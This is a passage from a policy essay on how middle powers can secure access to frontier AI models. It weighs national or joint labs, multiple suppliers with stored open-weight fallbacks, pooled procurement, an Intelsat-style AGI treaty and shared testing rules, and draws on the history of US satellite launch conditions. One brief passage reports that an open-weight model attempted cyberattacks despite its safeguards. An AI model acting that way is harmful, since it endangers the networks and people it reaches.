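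*Against Comparative Advantage* does not estimate the cost of the lab. The lab would have to "extend the open-source frontier", which means outdoing the best Chinese releases, and that would cost far more than readers might expect of a "fallback". A government that wanted only a trusted model for a few ministries could set a lower target.

### Rising costs and scarce skill

American firms spend more than middle powers can match, and each generation of models costs more than the last. Brookings cites expected capital spending of $700 billion by five American companies in 2026, an average of about $140 billion each. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year, so it could compete with one such company for a while, especially as it would not have to serve billions of users. Competing would become harder once American labs could pay for new models out of sales, while the project would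 have to ask its treasuries for more money. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, considers both a European frontier project and guaranteed access to foreign models, but concentrates on access because the project would be so expensive.

Money does not guarantee the necessary skill either. Meta has spent heavily and still struggled to reach the frontier, and Abecassis and colleagues suggest this is partly because it has too few leading researchers. They are more hopeful about middle powers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who now work in American labs, and it doesn't show how many would leave. Middle powers have also sold some of their best teams, and Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British company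 DeepMind a cautionary tale.

Middle powers still have some companies to build on. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) lists Mistral, valued at $14 billion, and Sakana AI in Tokyo among them. Leicht would absorb such companies' teams but not their brands, which have lost credibility with top researchers. A newer shortage, of good AI agents, may be harder to fix. Agents already do much of the work inside the leading labs, and Anthropic limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones. A new lab without good agents would fall further behind while it built its own.

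Advocates of building reply that these comparisons assume imported access is secure. A supplier state can use its power without cutting a country off completely. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that safety rules about who may use a model also give governments finer control over access, and that response times and usage limits already differ between customers. It cites reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos.

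The other reply is that people learn to train large models by training them, so a country that waits until it needs the skill will not have it. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports experts' warning that the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe. Both replies justify a modest national lab more easily than a $500 billion project. A country has reason to hold a reserve because its access can be revoked, and its people can learn some of the skill by training models below the frontier, though national programmes have had mixed results so far and it is unclear how much.

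### Borrowed technology and joint control

Leicht's project would start with American chips, American coding agents and staff trained in American labs. It could succeed only if it used that technology to develop independent capability before Washington stopped supplying it. Leicht is counting partly on Americans not taking the project seriously until it is too late to stop. A national fallback would give its builders more time, because it need not alarm anyone, but it too would probably run on American chips and would need replacing as models improve.

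A joint project must also be governable. Leicht would leave the founders alone, and Abecassis and colleagues also want independent management, combined with government oversight. Their precedents are the aircraft maker Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory. But governments that had each paid tens of billions would want data centres, jobs and priority access at home, and a lab that satisfied all of them might be too slow to catch up. For this reason, *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes starting with national labs and perhaps merging them later, which avoids the early quarrels but leaves each country with a smaller budget and fewer researchers.

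## The case for several suppliers and a fallback at home

A country that cannot afford a frontier lab and does not want to rely on one foreign developer can buy from several and keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines. Chatham House calls this hedging. India similarly took help from the United States, the Soviet Union and France for its space program. The modest aim is to prevent any single company or government from halting essential services by withdrawing a model.

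Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different supplier states, plus one open-weight fallback. Two cloud platforms that sell the same model count as one supplier, since the June 2026 shutdown hit customers of the major platforms at the same time. Two American developers protect a customer if one of them raises its prices or goes bankrupt, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider a real risk because the leading labs' borrowing has run far ahead of their earnings. But they do not protect against an order from Washington that covers both. In practice, choosing different supplier states means using one American developer and one Chinese developer.

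### Making models replaceable

A second contract is of little use if moving to it takes a year. The research institute ORF Middle East therefore advises governments to worry less about which model they adopt than about whether they could still switch to another. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, similarly holds that a country needs to be able to switch providers, impose conditions and adapt what it buys, but does not need to control every layer of AI. Belli would judge any "sovereign" project by whether it widens those choices, which counts against a local cloud that works with only one foreign provider.

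Switching depends on interoperability, which means that data, software and infrastructure from different suppliers work together through common standards. A tax office, for example, could send all its requests through its own software, which passes them to whichever model is in use, and store its records in a format any model can read. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that governments should pay for open-source versions of this connecting software, and that neighbouring countries should adopt the same standards so that global suppliers can't ignore them.

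Failover tests show whether these preparations work. Woodward and Rogoyski want organisations to practise switching regularly from a hosted model to an open-weight model run domestically for security-critical work. A useful test would last long enough to reveal slow responses and new kinds of error, since two models rarely respond to the same instructions the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski also want contracts to require notice before a supplier withdraws access, where suppliers will agree. If the preparations work, a cutoff makes a service worse without stopping it. Similarly, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control.

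### What the portfolio costs

The fallback is one part of a portfolio that Woodward and Rogoyski consider affordable for countries with little AI capability of their own. They give the costs only as orders of magnitude.

| Part | What it involves | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
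| Data and governance | National control of training and operational data, and legal power to audit systems in use | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Adapted national models | Further training of open-weight models for local languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model | Needs that the global market neglects |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests of models, and people able to run and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what the country has |

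Only the first of these keeps a service running after a cutoff. Its cost depends heavily on how many people the fallback has to serve. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Leicht's budget for a frontier project comes to a little under $100,000 per chip, including the data centre. At that price, one 64-chip installation would cost about $6 million, and $100 million would buy around sixteen. That may be enough for some ministries and the operators of the power grid, but it is far too little for a whole economy. Most private companies would have to make their own arrangements.

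Evaluation is easy to neglect, but without it a government can't tell which tasks the fallback can take over. The tests can be cheap. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had models attack a simulated corporate network, a full attempt cost about £65. People who can design such tests and act on the results are scarce. Belli similarly warns that a state using open-weight models is still dependent if it lacks people who can modify or audit them.

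Britain is already buying most of this portfolio. It has committed £2 billion to expand public compute and has strong public bodies for testing models, and a group of British firms is training an open-weight national model on a supercomputer in Bristol. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that its remaining risk is mainly diplomatic, because none of this spending guarantees continued access to American frontier models.

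### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now leads with 368.

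The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any figure depends partly on when it is measured. Several earlier flagship releases started between two and six months behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

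A model three or four months old may be good enough for many users. ORF Middle East thinks Chinese open-weight models can already handle most business work, and that companies then choose between models on price. In April 2026, DeepSeek priced its V4 models at about a seventh of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.7. By that month, Chinese models accounted for over 45 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, up from under 2 percent in October 2024. This is good evidence that developers who can choose freely often accept a somewhat weaker model, but it is less informative about hospitals or ministries.

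A small trial at Epoch AI was less encouraging (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers gave six models eleven tasks from their own work, such as writing short research reports and building data tools. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. Benchmark scores may therefore make a fallback look closer to the frontier than its users would find it.

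The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. It scored 160, between two OpenAI models released in March and April 2026. The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

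That comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the new model on simulated networks, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds the model level with one of the best closed models of June, about five months before the weights came out. AISI's earlier estimate of the lag, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag therefore seems to have shrunk during the past year and then held roughly steady.

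A lag of five or six months matters more for some defensive jobs than for others. Woodward and Rogoyski note that sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first often don't require a frontier model. But they call a trailing model "a floor, not parity", because attackers' tools improve quickly. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in the NCSC's simulated attack to completing more than half of it.

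### Chinese weights, and who could restrict them

Both Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are Chinese. A government that rules out Chinese models can use Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, but by Raschka's measure Ergo was 177 days behind, almost three months more than Kimi. That extra delay is tolerable for a defence ministry that worries about hidden behaviour in a Chinese model. Choosing Ergo would not remove the worry altogether, because developers of open-weight models seldom publish their training data or methods, wherever they are based. ORF Middle East argues that open weights shift the opacity from the relationship with the supplier to the model itself, so the buyer is choosing between two kinds of dependence.

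Either supplier state could also cut off new releases. Beijing could forbid its companies to publish future models, perhaps after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. It already claims authority beyond its borders. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore.

The US government could restrict the use of Chinese model weights. Reports in July that it was considering this led a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta to defend open-weight models publicly, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the other side. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the government debated a ban and decided against one. ORF Middle East still expects American agencies to scrutinise foreign companies that rely on Chinese models, much as they did with Huawei's telephone networks. If a country uses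 both an American and a Chinese supplier, the American supplier or the US government may object.

The advocates reply that nobody can recall weights a country already holds. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore tell governments to store the files locally, with enough machines to run them, because a foreign download site or hosting service can disappear as suddenly as a hosted model. The machines will mostly contain American chips, but installed chips keep working after Washington bans further sales.

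A stored open-weight model is a good fallback in a sudden cutoff, but it becomes less useful the longer the cutoff lasts, because the frontier moves on while the model stays the same. If all new open-weight releases stopped today, a fallback that is now three months behind would be fifteen months behind in a year. Further training could keep it useful for particular jobs, and a country could eventually train a replacement, since the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Even so, stored weights mainly give a country time to negotiate or find another supplier, with perhaps a year or two of adequate service in the meantime.

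The same permanence worries people concerned with safety. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. In a joint British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks even with its original safeguards in place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar finding about GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model.

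For a middle power, this is more an argument against publishing such models than against using them, since attackers will have the weights whether or not a health ministry does. But the ministry has to supply the protections that a hosted service would normally include, such as limits on what the model can access and monitoring for misuse. This raises the cost of the fallback and the need for skilled staff.

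### Buying together to keep alternatives alive

A country can switch suppliers only if another one exists. Belli makes this point about interoperability, which common standards alone cannot provide, and recommends that governments pool their purchases. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, compared with up to €10 billion in public money for the planned gigafactories. In a more detailed proposal, Brookings wants European, Japanese and South Korean governments to commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain fields, for a fixed period, to systems that meet common requirements for security and control. Critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics would come first.

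The commitments would be binding and reciprocal. Japanese and Korean suppliers could compete for European contracts, and European suppliers for Japanese and Korean ones, which would give each a larger market. Companies could borrow against guaranteed orders, and early customers would generate the operating data that industrial AI needs. Much of the money is already in public budgets, so the EU would not need all its members to agree on new taxes or joint borrowing. Brookings also proposes that the coalition buy and stockpile advanced chips together, although a stockpile loses value quickly when each generation of chips is much better than the last.

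Leicht's objection to national champions, that governments may pay for worse tools to keep a supplier in business, applies here too. The Brookings proposal limits this risk by concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where it matters who operates the technology and under whose law. It would also let suppliers build on American or Chinese open-weight models where this is safe, so the coalition would not have to pay for another general-purpose model. The proposal is much less convincing for ordinary office software, where a ministry would give up quality for little extra security.

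World Trade Organization and EU rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers. Brookings would rely on the security exceptions, which are narrower than a general right to buy from friends. American retaliation may be a bigger obstacle. Washington could attach conditions to chip exports, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or put tariffs on semiconductors. Under a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August, members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, may not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the letter had been sent.

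Brookings advises the coalition to stay in Pax Silica and present joint procurement as a way to make supply chains more resilient. Members that stopped contributing or closed their markets would lose access to shared compute and models. This would give a government under American pressure a reason to stay, but only once the coalition had built enough compute and models for losing access to matter.

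## The case for shared institutions and common rules

Middle powers can keep rival suppliers in business by buying together, but the companies that build frontier models, and their governments, would still decide who may use them. Some writers want dependent states to seek a share of that control instead of building frontier models of their own. The most ambitious proposal is a treaty organisation that would own the models. It would be simpler for foreigners to buy shares in the companies, or for middle powers to agree on how to test models, report accidents and set conditions for their markets.

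### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, looks for a precedent for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Earlier proposals mostly took the Manhattan Project or CERN as their model. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system, because they expect AGI's main uses to be commercial. In Intelsat's early years, the United States had most of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions.

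They leave membership and voting shares open. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes both and adds a draft treaty, while warning that many of the specifics are surely wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including France, India and China, could buy in later, and so could large companies. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join.

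The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity. The other eight founders would share 15 percent, or just under 2 percent each on average. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no vote.

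Most questions would need only a simple majority of the votes, which Washington would hold alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the models, what constraints the models follow, when to deploy them and which countries are in good standing.

The founders' rule would probably constrain the United States more than the vote count would. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those votes lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly over two-thirds. It would still need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block it. The allies could stop it from deploying a model they considered unsafe or from removing a country from the list, but they could not make it deploy a model they wanted, because they could never outvote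 it.

Votes would count for little if American officials could take over the data centres once AGI existed, so the proposal puts half the compute in other founding countries and gives every founder's leader access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect a stored model better than one already running on American soil, because a model ordinarily has to be decrypted to run. Forethought's essay on how middle powers can avoid getting trounced describes a harsher remedy, in which allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdraws access. Few governments would dare to make that threat over a commercial dispute.

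Members would get profits, influence and the right to buy frontier chips in return for their money. They could not train models with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its permission. Countries in good standing that did not join would get cheap but restricted access to models, a share of profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would hire one or more existing labs and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

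Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a 15 percent stake would cost $150 billion. This is well below Leicht's figure of $500 billion for a four-year project without the United States, but it would buy only a minority stake in one run.

### Why Washington might agree

The United States leads in AI, so it would need a reason to share control. The project would offer it help with the cost, access to allied researchers, first claim on scarce chips, and a monopoly on AGI largely under its control. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, supply China instead, or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States depends on allies far more for AI than it did for satellites. This gives the allies more leverage, though it may make them hold out for better terms and slow the talks.

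The Intelsat precedent may work against the proposal in one respect. When the allies negotiated Intelsat's first agreement, everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and Washington agreed to renegotiate later in exchange for a quick deal on favourable terms. The draft AGI treaty copies this, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its lead to grow, and its share of the world's compute is rising. AGI would also matter much more to the military than communications satellites did, which makes sharing it harder.

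The politics would have to change substantially. Forethought thinks the project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, but thinks they will more probably see AI as something like electricity or the internet. Forethought calls the project desirable only tentatively, because it could be slow and bureaucratic and could concentrate too much power. The plan is best kept ready in case a shock makes governments willing to consider it.

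### Shares in the companies instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to companies, with people and governments around the world buying shares in one or more of them. The host government would set the rules these companies operate under. Different classes of shares could carry different numbers of votes, and a single foreign country might own up to, say, 20 percent. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad to make expropriation harder.

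Bostrom prefers this to an international organisation for practical reasons. Investors and courts already know how property rights work, whereas a new treaty body would be untested. The body could take years to negotiate, which matters if AGI is close, and might then be too slow to compete. Powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to defend the arrangement. These objections apply most strongly to a body like the United Nations, with staff from nearly 200 countries, and less to a project with nine founders that contracts the work out to an existing lab, although that project would also need a treaty.

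Ownership would be unequal, but less unequal than under some alternatives. Bostrom compares distributions by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and 1 when one person has everything. Stock ownership worldwide has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. An AGI project owned by the American government would have one of 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 96 percent of the world's people would have none.

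Owning shares in an AI company entitles a country to part of its profits, but does not guarantee access to its models. Bostrom accepts that the host government could still restrict sales abroad. A foreign wealth fund with a tenth of Anthropic's shares in June 2026 could not have overruled the US government's directive. Foreign governments could still respond in other ways, such as regulating products at home or, as a last resort, seizing data centres on their own soil. Bostrom calls this shareholding arrangement "basically the status quo" and supports it without great conviction. It appeals to middle powers mainly because they can start buying shares without a treaty. Dividends could make up for some of the income that AI moves abroad, but would not keep a hospital's AI system running if the country lost access.

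### Common tests, incident reports and market rules

A modest form of cooperation leaves ownership unchanged. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that other middle powers increasingly recognise that they need to cooperate, and calls for Britain to help. Britain's best asset for this is AISI. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April Technology Secretary Liz Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners. She said that other countries had become very interested in AISI's work after it showed that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses.

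Testing could bring influence as well as information. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI systems will remain opaque, so authority will shift from the engineers who build them to whoever runs the audits and certification schemes. The United States and China also cannot reliably verify each other's capabilities or promises, which leaves an opening for a technically capable third country. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on middle powers' part in making AI safe, and listed independent evaluation and neutral verification among their possible roles. Anyone can test open weights, but limited access to closed models is the weak point of this approach, because a foreign institute can test an unreleased one only with the developer's permission.

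Incident reporting needs less cooperation from developers, since hospitals, banks and other users can report failures too. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, starting with common categories and secure channels. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, but nobody set a timetable.

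The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 covers testing and incident reporting (text in Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Nine governments signed it, including Britain, France, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories agree to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The commitments on outside evaluation and incidents are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the parties will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incidents. The declaration sets no penalties. The American and Chinese governments did not sign it,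 nor did Google or Meta.

The two governments also did not join a September call for stronger oversight of frontier AI, reported in The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) ahead of the UN General Assembly. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but concedes that these would need both powers' support. An earlier Chatham House paper (2026) describes coordination as nearly impossible under present conditions and advises governments to prepare for an AI crisis that might change those conditions.

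Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, suggests starting with small groups whose members hold different parts of the supply chain. Their laws could differ as long as their rules produced equivalent safety and accountability. Even these small groups would need to organise before Washington does. The US-led Pax Silica already has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June despite France's initial opposition. Brookings sees this as a sign that middle powers fall back on an American framework when they have none of their own.

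### Whether foreign rules can bind American developers

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that attempts to govern frontier development from abroad mostly fail and are becoming harmful. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which formally covers only what companies may sell in Europe. But a developer will not train a separate model for one market, so in practice the Act affects how it trains every model. Leicht considers the safety provisions for general-purpose models the best part of the Act. But if one of them became seriously burdensome, the developer could ask the US administration to intervene, and European governments would have to fear retaliation. Leicht also doubts that the European effort gained much, because California law already requires some of the same disclosure.

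Such rules used to work partly because few politicians noticed them. Officials could agree on technical requirements, and companies would build compliance departments around them before anyone objected. AI is now too prominent for that, and Leicht expects even a Democratic administration to resist such rules. Pursuing them anyway could use up a government's limited leverage over the United States, which it may need to secure access or investment. American opponents of regulation can also dismiss safety rules as European. Leicht recommends that safety advocates instead help middle powers defend themselves against misuse and protect their economies.

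Some governments are not persuaded that they need shared institutions and common rules. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that smaller democracies are steadily gaining the leverage to set their own terms for companies that want to operate within their borders. This is a good argument for rules about how a product affects local users, but a weaker one for rules that would make a lab in California delay a model or change how it trains.

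Some of the modest proposals would also work without binding anyone. If ten countries share incident reports, each can fix its own hospitals or power grid sooner, whatever the developers do. The resilience work that Leicht prefers would need this kind of information. The Paris signatures show that leading American companies will accept some common duties without a law. But the promises so far are easy to keep, so they are little evidence of what those companies would do if a promise delayed a profitable release.

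### What would make votes or markets count

Votes in a shared project would give partners real influence only if Washington stood to lose something by ignoring them, even after the project succeeded. Allied chip supplies are the obvious source of such leverage, but MacAskill and Hadshar note that this dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. Partners would then have to rely on the kill switches and divided weights for leverage.

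Market rules work only if a developer would lose more by leaving than by complying. A large market makes this more likely, and several markets with the same rule make it more likely still, because a developer cannot then leave one market as a warning to the others. Market size matters less when compute is scarce, because a developer that leaves one country can sell the same capacity elsewhere.

A government's ability to enforce a strict rule also depends on how much the country would lose if the developer left. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, the government can enforce the rule and let its companies use an open-weight model if the developer leaves. A large premium gives the government much more to lose, and gives Washington more reason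 to restrict access regardless of the rule. Winter-Levy and colleagues find that supply-chain chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that are worst for middle powers.

However, using a chokepoint can weaken it. Liu recounts that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers.

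## How suppliers refused launches and AI models, or set conditions

Every strategy for access to frontier AI depends on a guess about how often supplier states refuse, and why. AI offers little evidence because the US government first used export controls to cut off access to a running model in June 2026, but the record for launches is much longer.

### American launches for Europe, 1964 to 1974

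In the 1960s, American officials worried that European rockets could carry nuclear warheads and that European communications satellites could compete with the American-led Intelsat. President Johnson's administration addressed each concern in a separate directive, called a National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM).

NSAM 294, issued in April 1964, restricted US help with France's nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them. France had tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and was developing missiles, so the directive limited help with French launchers too.

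NSAM 338, a US directive of September 1965, barred agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own communications satellite systems. A government that wanted American satellite or launcher technology had to promise in writing to use it within Intelsat's rules. The directive made one exception, under which the United States would serve allies' security needs with its own satellites.

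NASA's administrator, James Webb, complained that the two directives were straining relations with Europe, and policy softened a little. In July 1966 Johnson approved an offer of rockets, parts and technology to the European organisation developing the joint launcher Europa, provided that none of it went into missiles. Officials hoped that engineers busy with civilian rockets would have less time for military ones. A revised NSAM 338, issued in July 1967, referred to international cooperation in space instead of a single global system, but still required help with communications satellites to fit Intelsat's rules. Officials now expected regional systems to appear anyway, and wanted them inside Intelsat, where the United States could influence them.

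France and West Germany tested the new policy in 1968 by asking NASA to launch two communications satellites called Symphonie. NASA's answer reached Robert Aubinière, the head of the French space agency, on 31 October. NASA would launch both for a fee if the two sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. Any later operational system would have to comply with Intelsat's rules.

Symphonie was an experimental satellite, so it could demonstrate that it relayed telephone calls but not earn money from them. Its backers wanted French and German companies to be ready to build an operational European system. For a government planning a commercial service, NASA's terms were close to a refusal, because they gave no assurance that anyone would launch such a system. Symphonie's successor would need to satisfy an organisation in which the American company Comsat had enough votes to block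 it.

Declassified papers show that at least one White House office saw launches as a source of leverage over other countries. In *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, dated 5 November, O'Malley (1968) advised James O'Connell, President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, to oppose a European proposal for regional satellite systems that would not need Intelsat's approval. The next day O'Connell wrote that no country could set up such a system without launch services, and that "this is the one area where the United States can protect its commitments".

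O'Connell also wanted to hold back Canada, which had asked for help with a domestic communications satellite. If Washington agreed without conditions, France would demand the same for Symphonie. Besides American sales, O'Connell was concerned that regional systems would suit the heaviest users, neglect small countries, and make it easier for the Soviet Union to build a rival network, Intersputnik.

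A telegram in the same file, from the American embassy in Paris, suggests that the answer was not simply a refusal. It reports that Aubinière personally thought the answer was good, and that a French foreign ministry official called it favourable but regretted that "experimental" seemed to exclude even regular government traffic. The harsher reading comes partly from an interview Aubinière gave in 1991. The two accounts are compatible, since the offer was acceptable for Symphonie itself but discouraging for later projects.

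The terms then changed several times. In October 1970, during talks about a European share in NASA's programs after Apollo, the State Department offered to launch a European satellite unless Intelsat found against it. The Europeans took this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to vote against a satellite to block its launch. Four months later the State Department wrote that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the change.

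President Nixon announced the policy in October 1972. The United States would launch satellites for other countries if the projects were peaceful and consistent with international agreements. For communications satellites, its help depended largely on whether Intelsat or the United States had supported the system. American officials thought this left them free to help even if Intelsat objected, but Europeans read it as making Intelsat's recommendations binding.

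By 1973 France and West Germany had no European rocket for their Symphonie satellites, because the launcher meant to carry them had failed in November 1971 and been cancelled by governments. They turned to both superpowers. The Soviet Union could not offer a launch before 1976, but the United States could offer one in 1975. In June 1974 France and West Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and agreed to follow Intelsat's decisions if it ever became operational. American rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975.

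Airbus's *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, a company history, describes the result as a ban on any commercial use. Symphonie's managers thought the motive was protectionist, because American manufacturers did not yet make communications satellites that could stay oriented without spinning. Airbus's predecessors built Symphonie, so the company is not a neutral source, but the lobbying in 1971 makes the complaint believable.

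### Whether the conditions caused Ariane

Many French officials said the United States had prompted Europe to build Ariane, the launcher that ministers approved in July 1973. According to Airbus, Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, said the treatment of Symphonie helped bring it about. André Lebeau, another former head, went further and argued that Europe would never have agreed to build Ariane if Washington had sold the two Symphonie launches without conditions.

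Ministers approved Ariane eleven months before the launch agreement of June 1974, so their decision could have been a response to the terms Washington offered between 1968 and 1972, but not to the final ban on commercial use.

Those terms applied to all of Europe, but governments drew different conclusions. France and Belgium wanted a European launcher throughout. Britain had preferred American rockets since at least 1966 because it expected them to be cheaper and better. West Germany withdrew its support after the November 1971 failure. Britain and West Germany accepted Ariane in 1973 as part of a bargain that also gave them projects they preferred. The need for that bargain suggests that American conditions alone were not enough to make a country want its own rocket.

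France also had its own reasons to want a launcher. It was building a nuclear force, it feared that American companies would dominate advanced industries, and its engineers had already put satellites into orbit on a national rocket. American policy probably mattered most in the debate inside France, where some officials opposed a launcher and its supporters could point to Washington's changing letters. The final vote was close enough that American policy may have decided the outcome, so Lebeau could be right even if it was not the main cause.

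In the 1970s, the same American launch terms strengthened the case for building a launcher in a country that already wanted one, but left Britain content to keep buying launches. This history only partly supports some advocates of national or joint AI models, who expect a refusal to persuade governments to build.

### How often launches went ahead without a dispute

Quarrels over launch permission were rare, but histories of space policy dwell on Symphonie because it caused one. Launch records show that between April 1962 and the end of 1974, American rockets carried more than thirty satellites for Canada, European countries and European organisations. Most were scientific, like Ariel 1 and Alouette 1, and NASA often charged nothing for the launch. Some were British military communications satellites, which fell under the exception for allies' security needs.

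Civil communications satellites were a much smaller group, and the United States treated them differently. By August 1975 American rockets had launched five for owners in other countries. Canada could sell services from its three Anik satellites, but the owners of the two Symphonie satellites could not sell services from theirs. Indonesia could also sell services from its Palapa satellite, launched in 1976.

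Hughes, an American company, was the main builder of both Anik and Palapa, while Symphonie was European. This fits a trade motive, but another possible motive was protecting Intelsat. Anik and Palapa served their own countries, whereas France had talked of using Symphonie to compete with Intelsat in Africa, the Caribbean and Quebec. With so few cases, the two motives are hard to separate.

The United States also continued to launch European satellites after the quarrel, including OTS-2, an experimental communications satellite that flew on a Delta rocket in 1978. American allies therefore had little reason to fear a refusal for scientific or military satellites, but they could not be sure of a launch for commercial ones. This count excludes projects that governments dropped because they expected a refusal.

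### Canada, the UAE and the loss of Soyuz

In later decades the United States could also influence launches on other countries' rockets through its export controls on satellites and their parts. Van Fenema (1999) argues in *The international trade in launch services* that these controls had a decisive influence on satellite makers and foreign launch companies. National security still shaped the launch business, long after airlines had shed their military origins.

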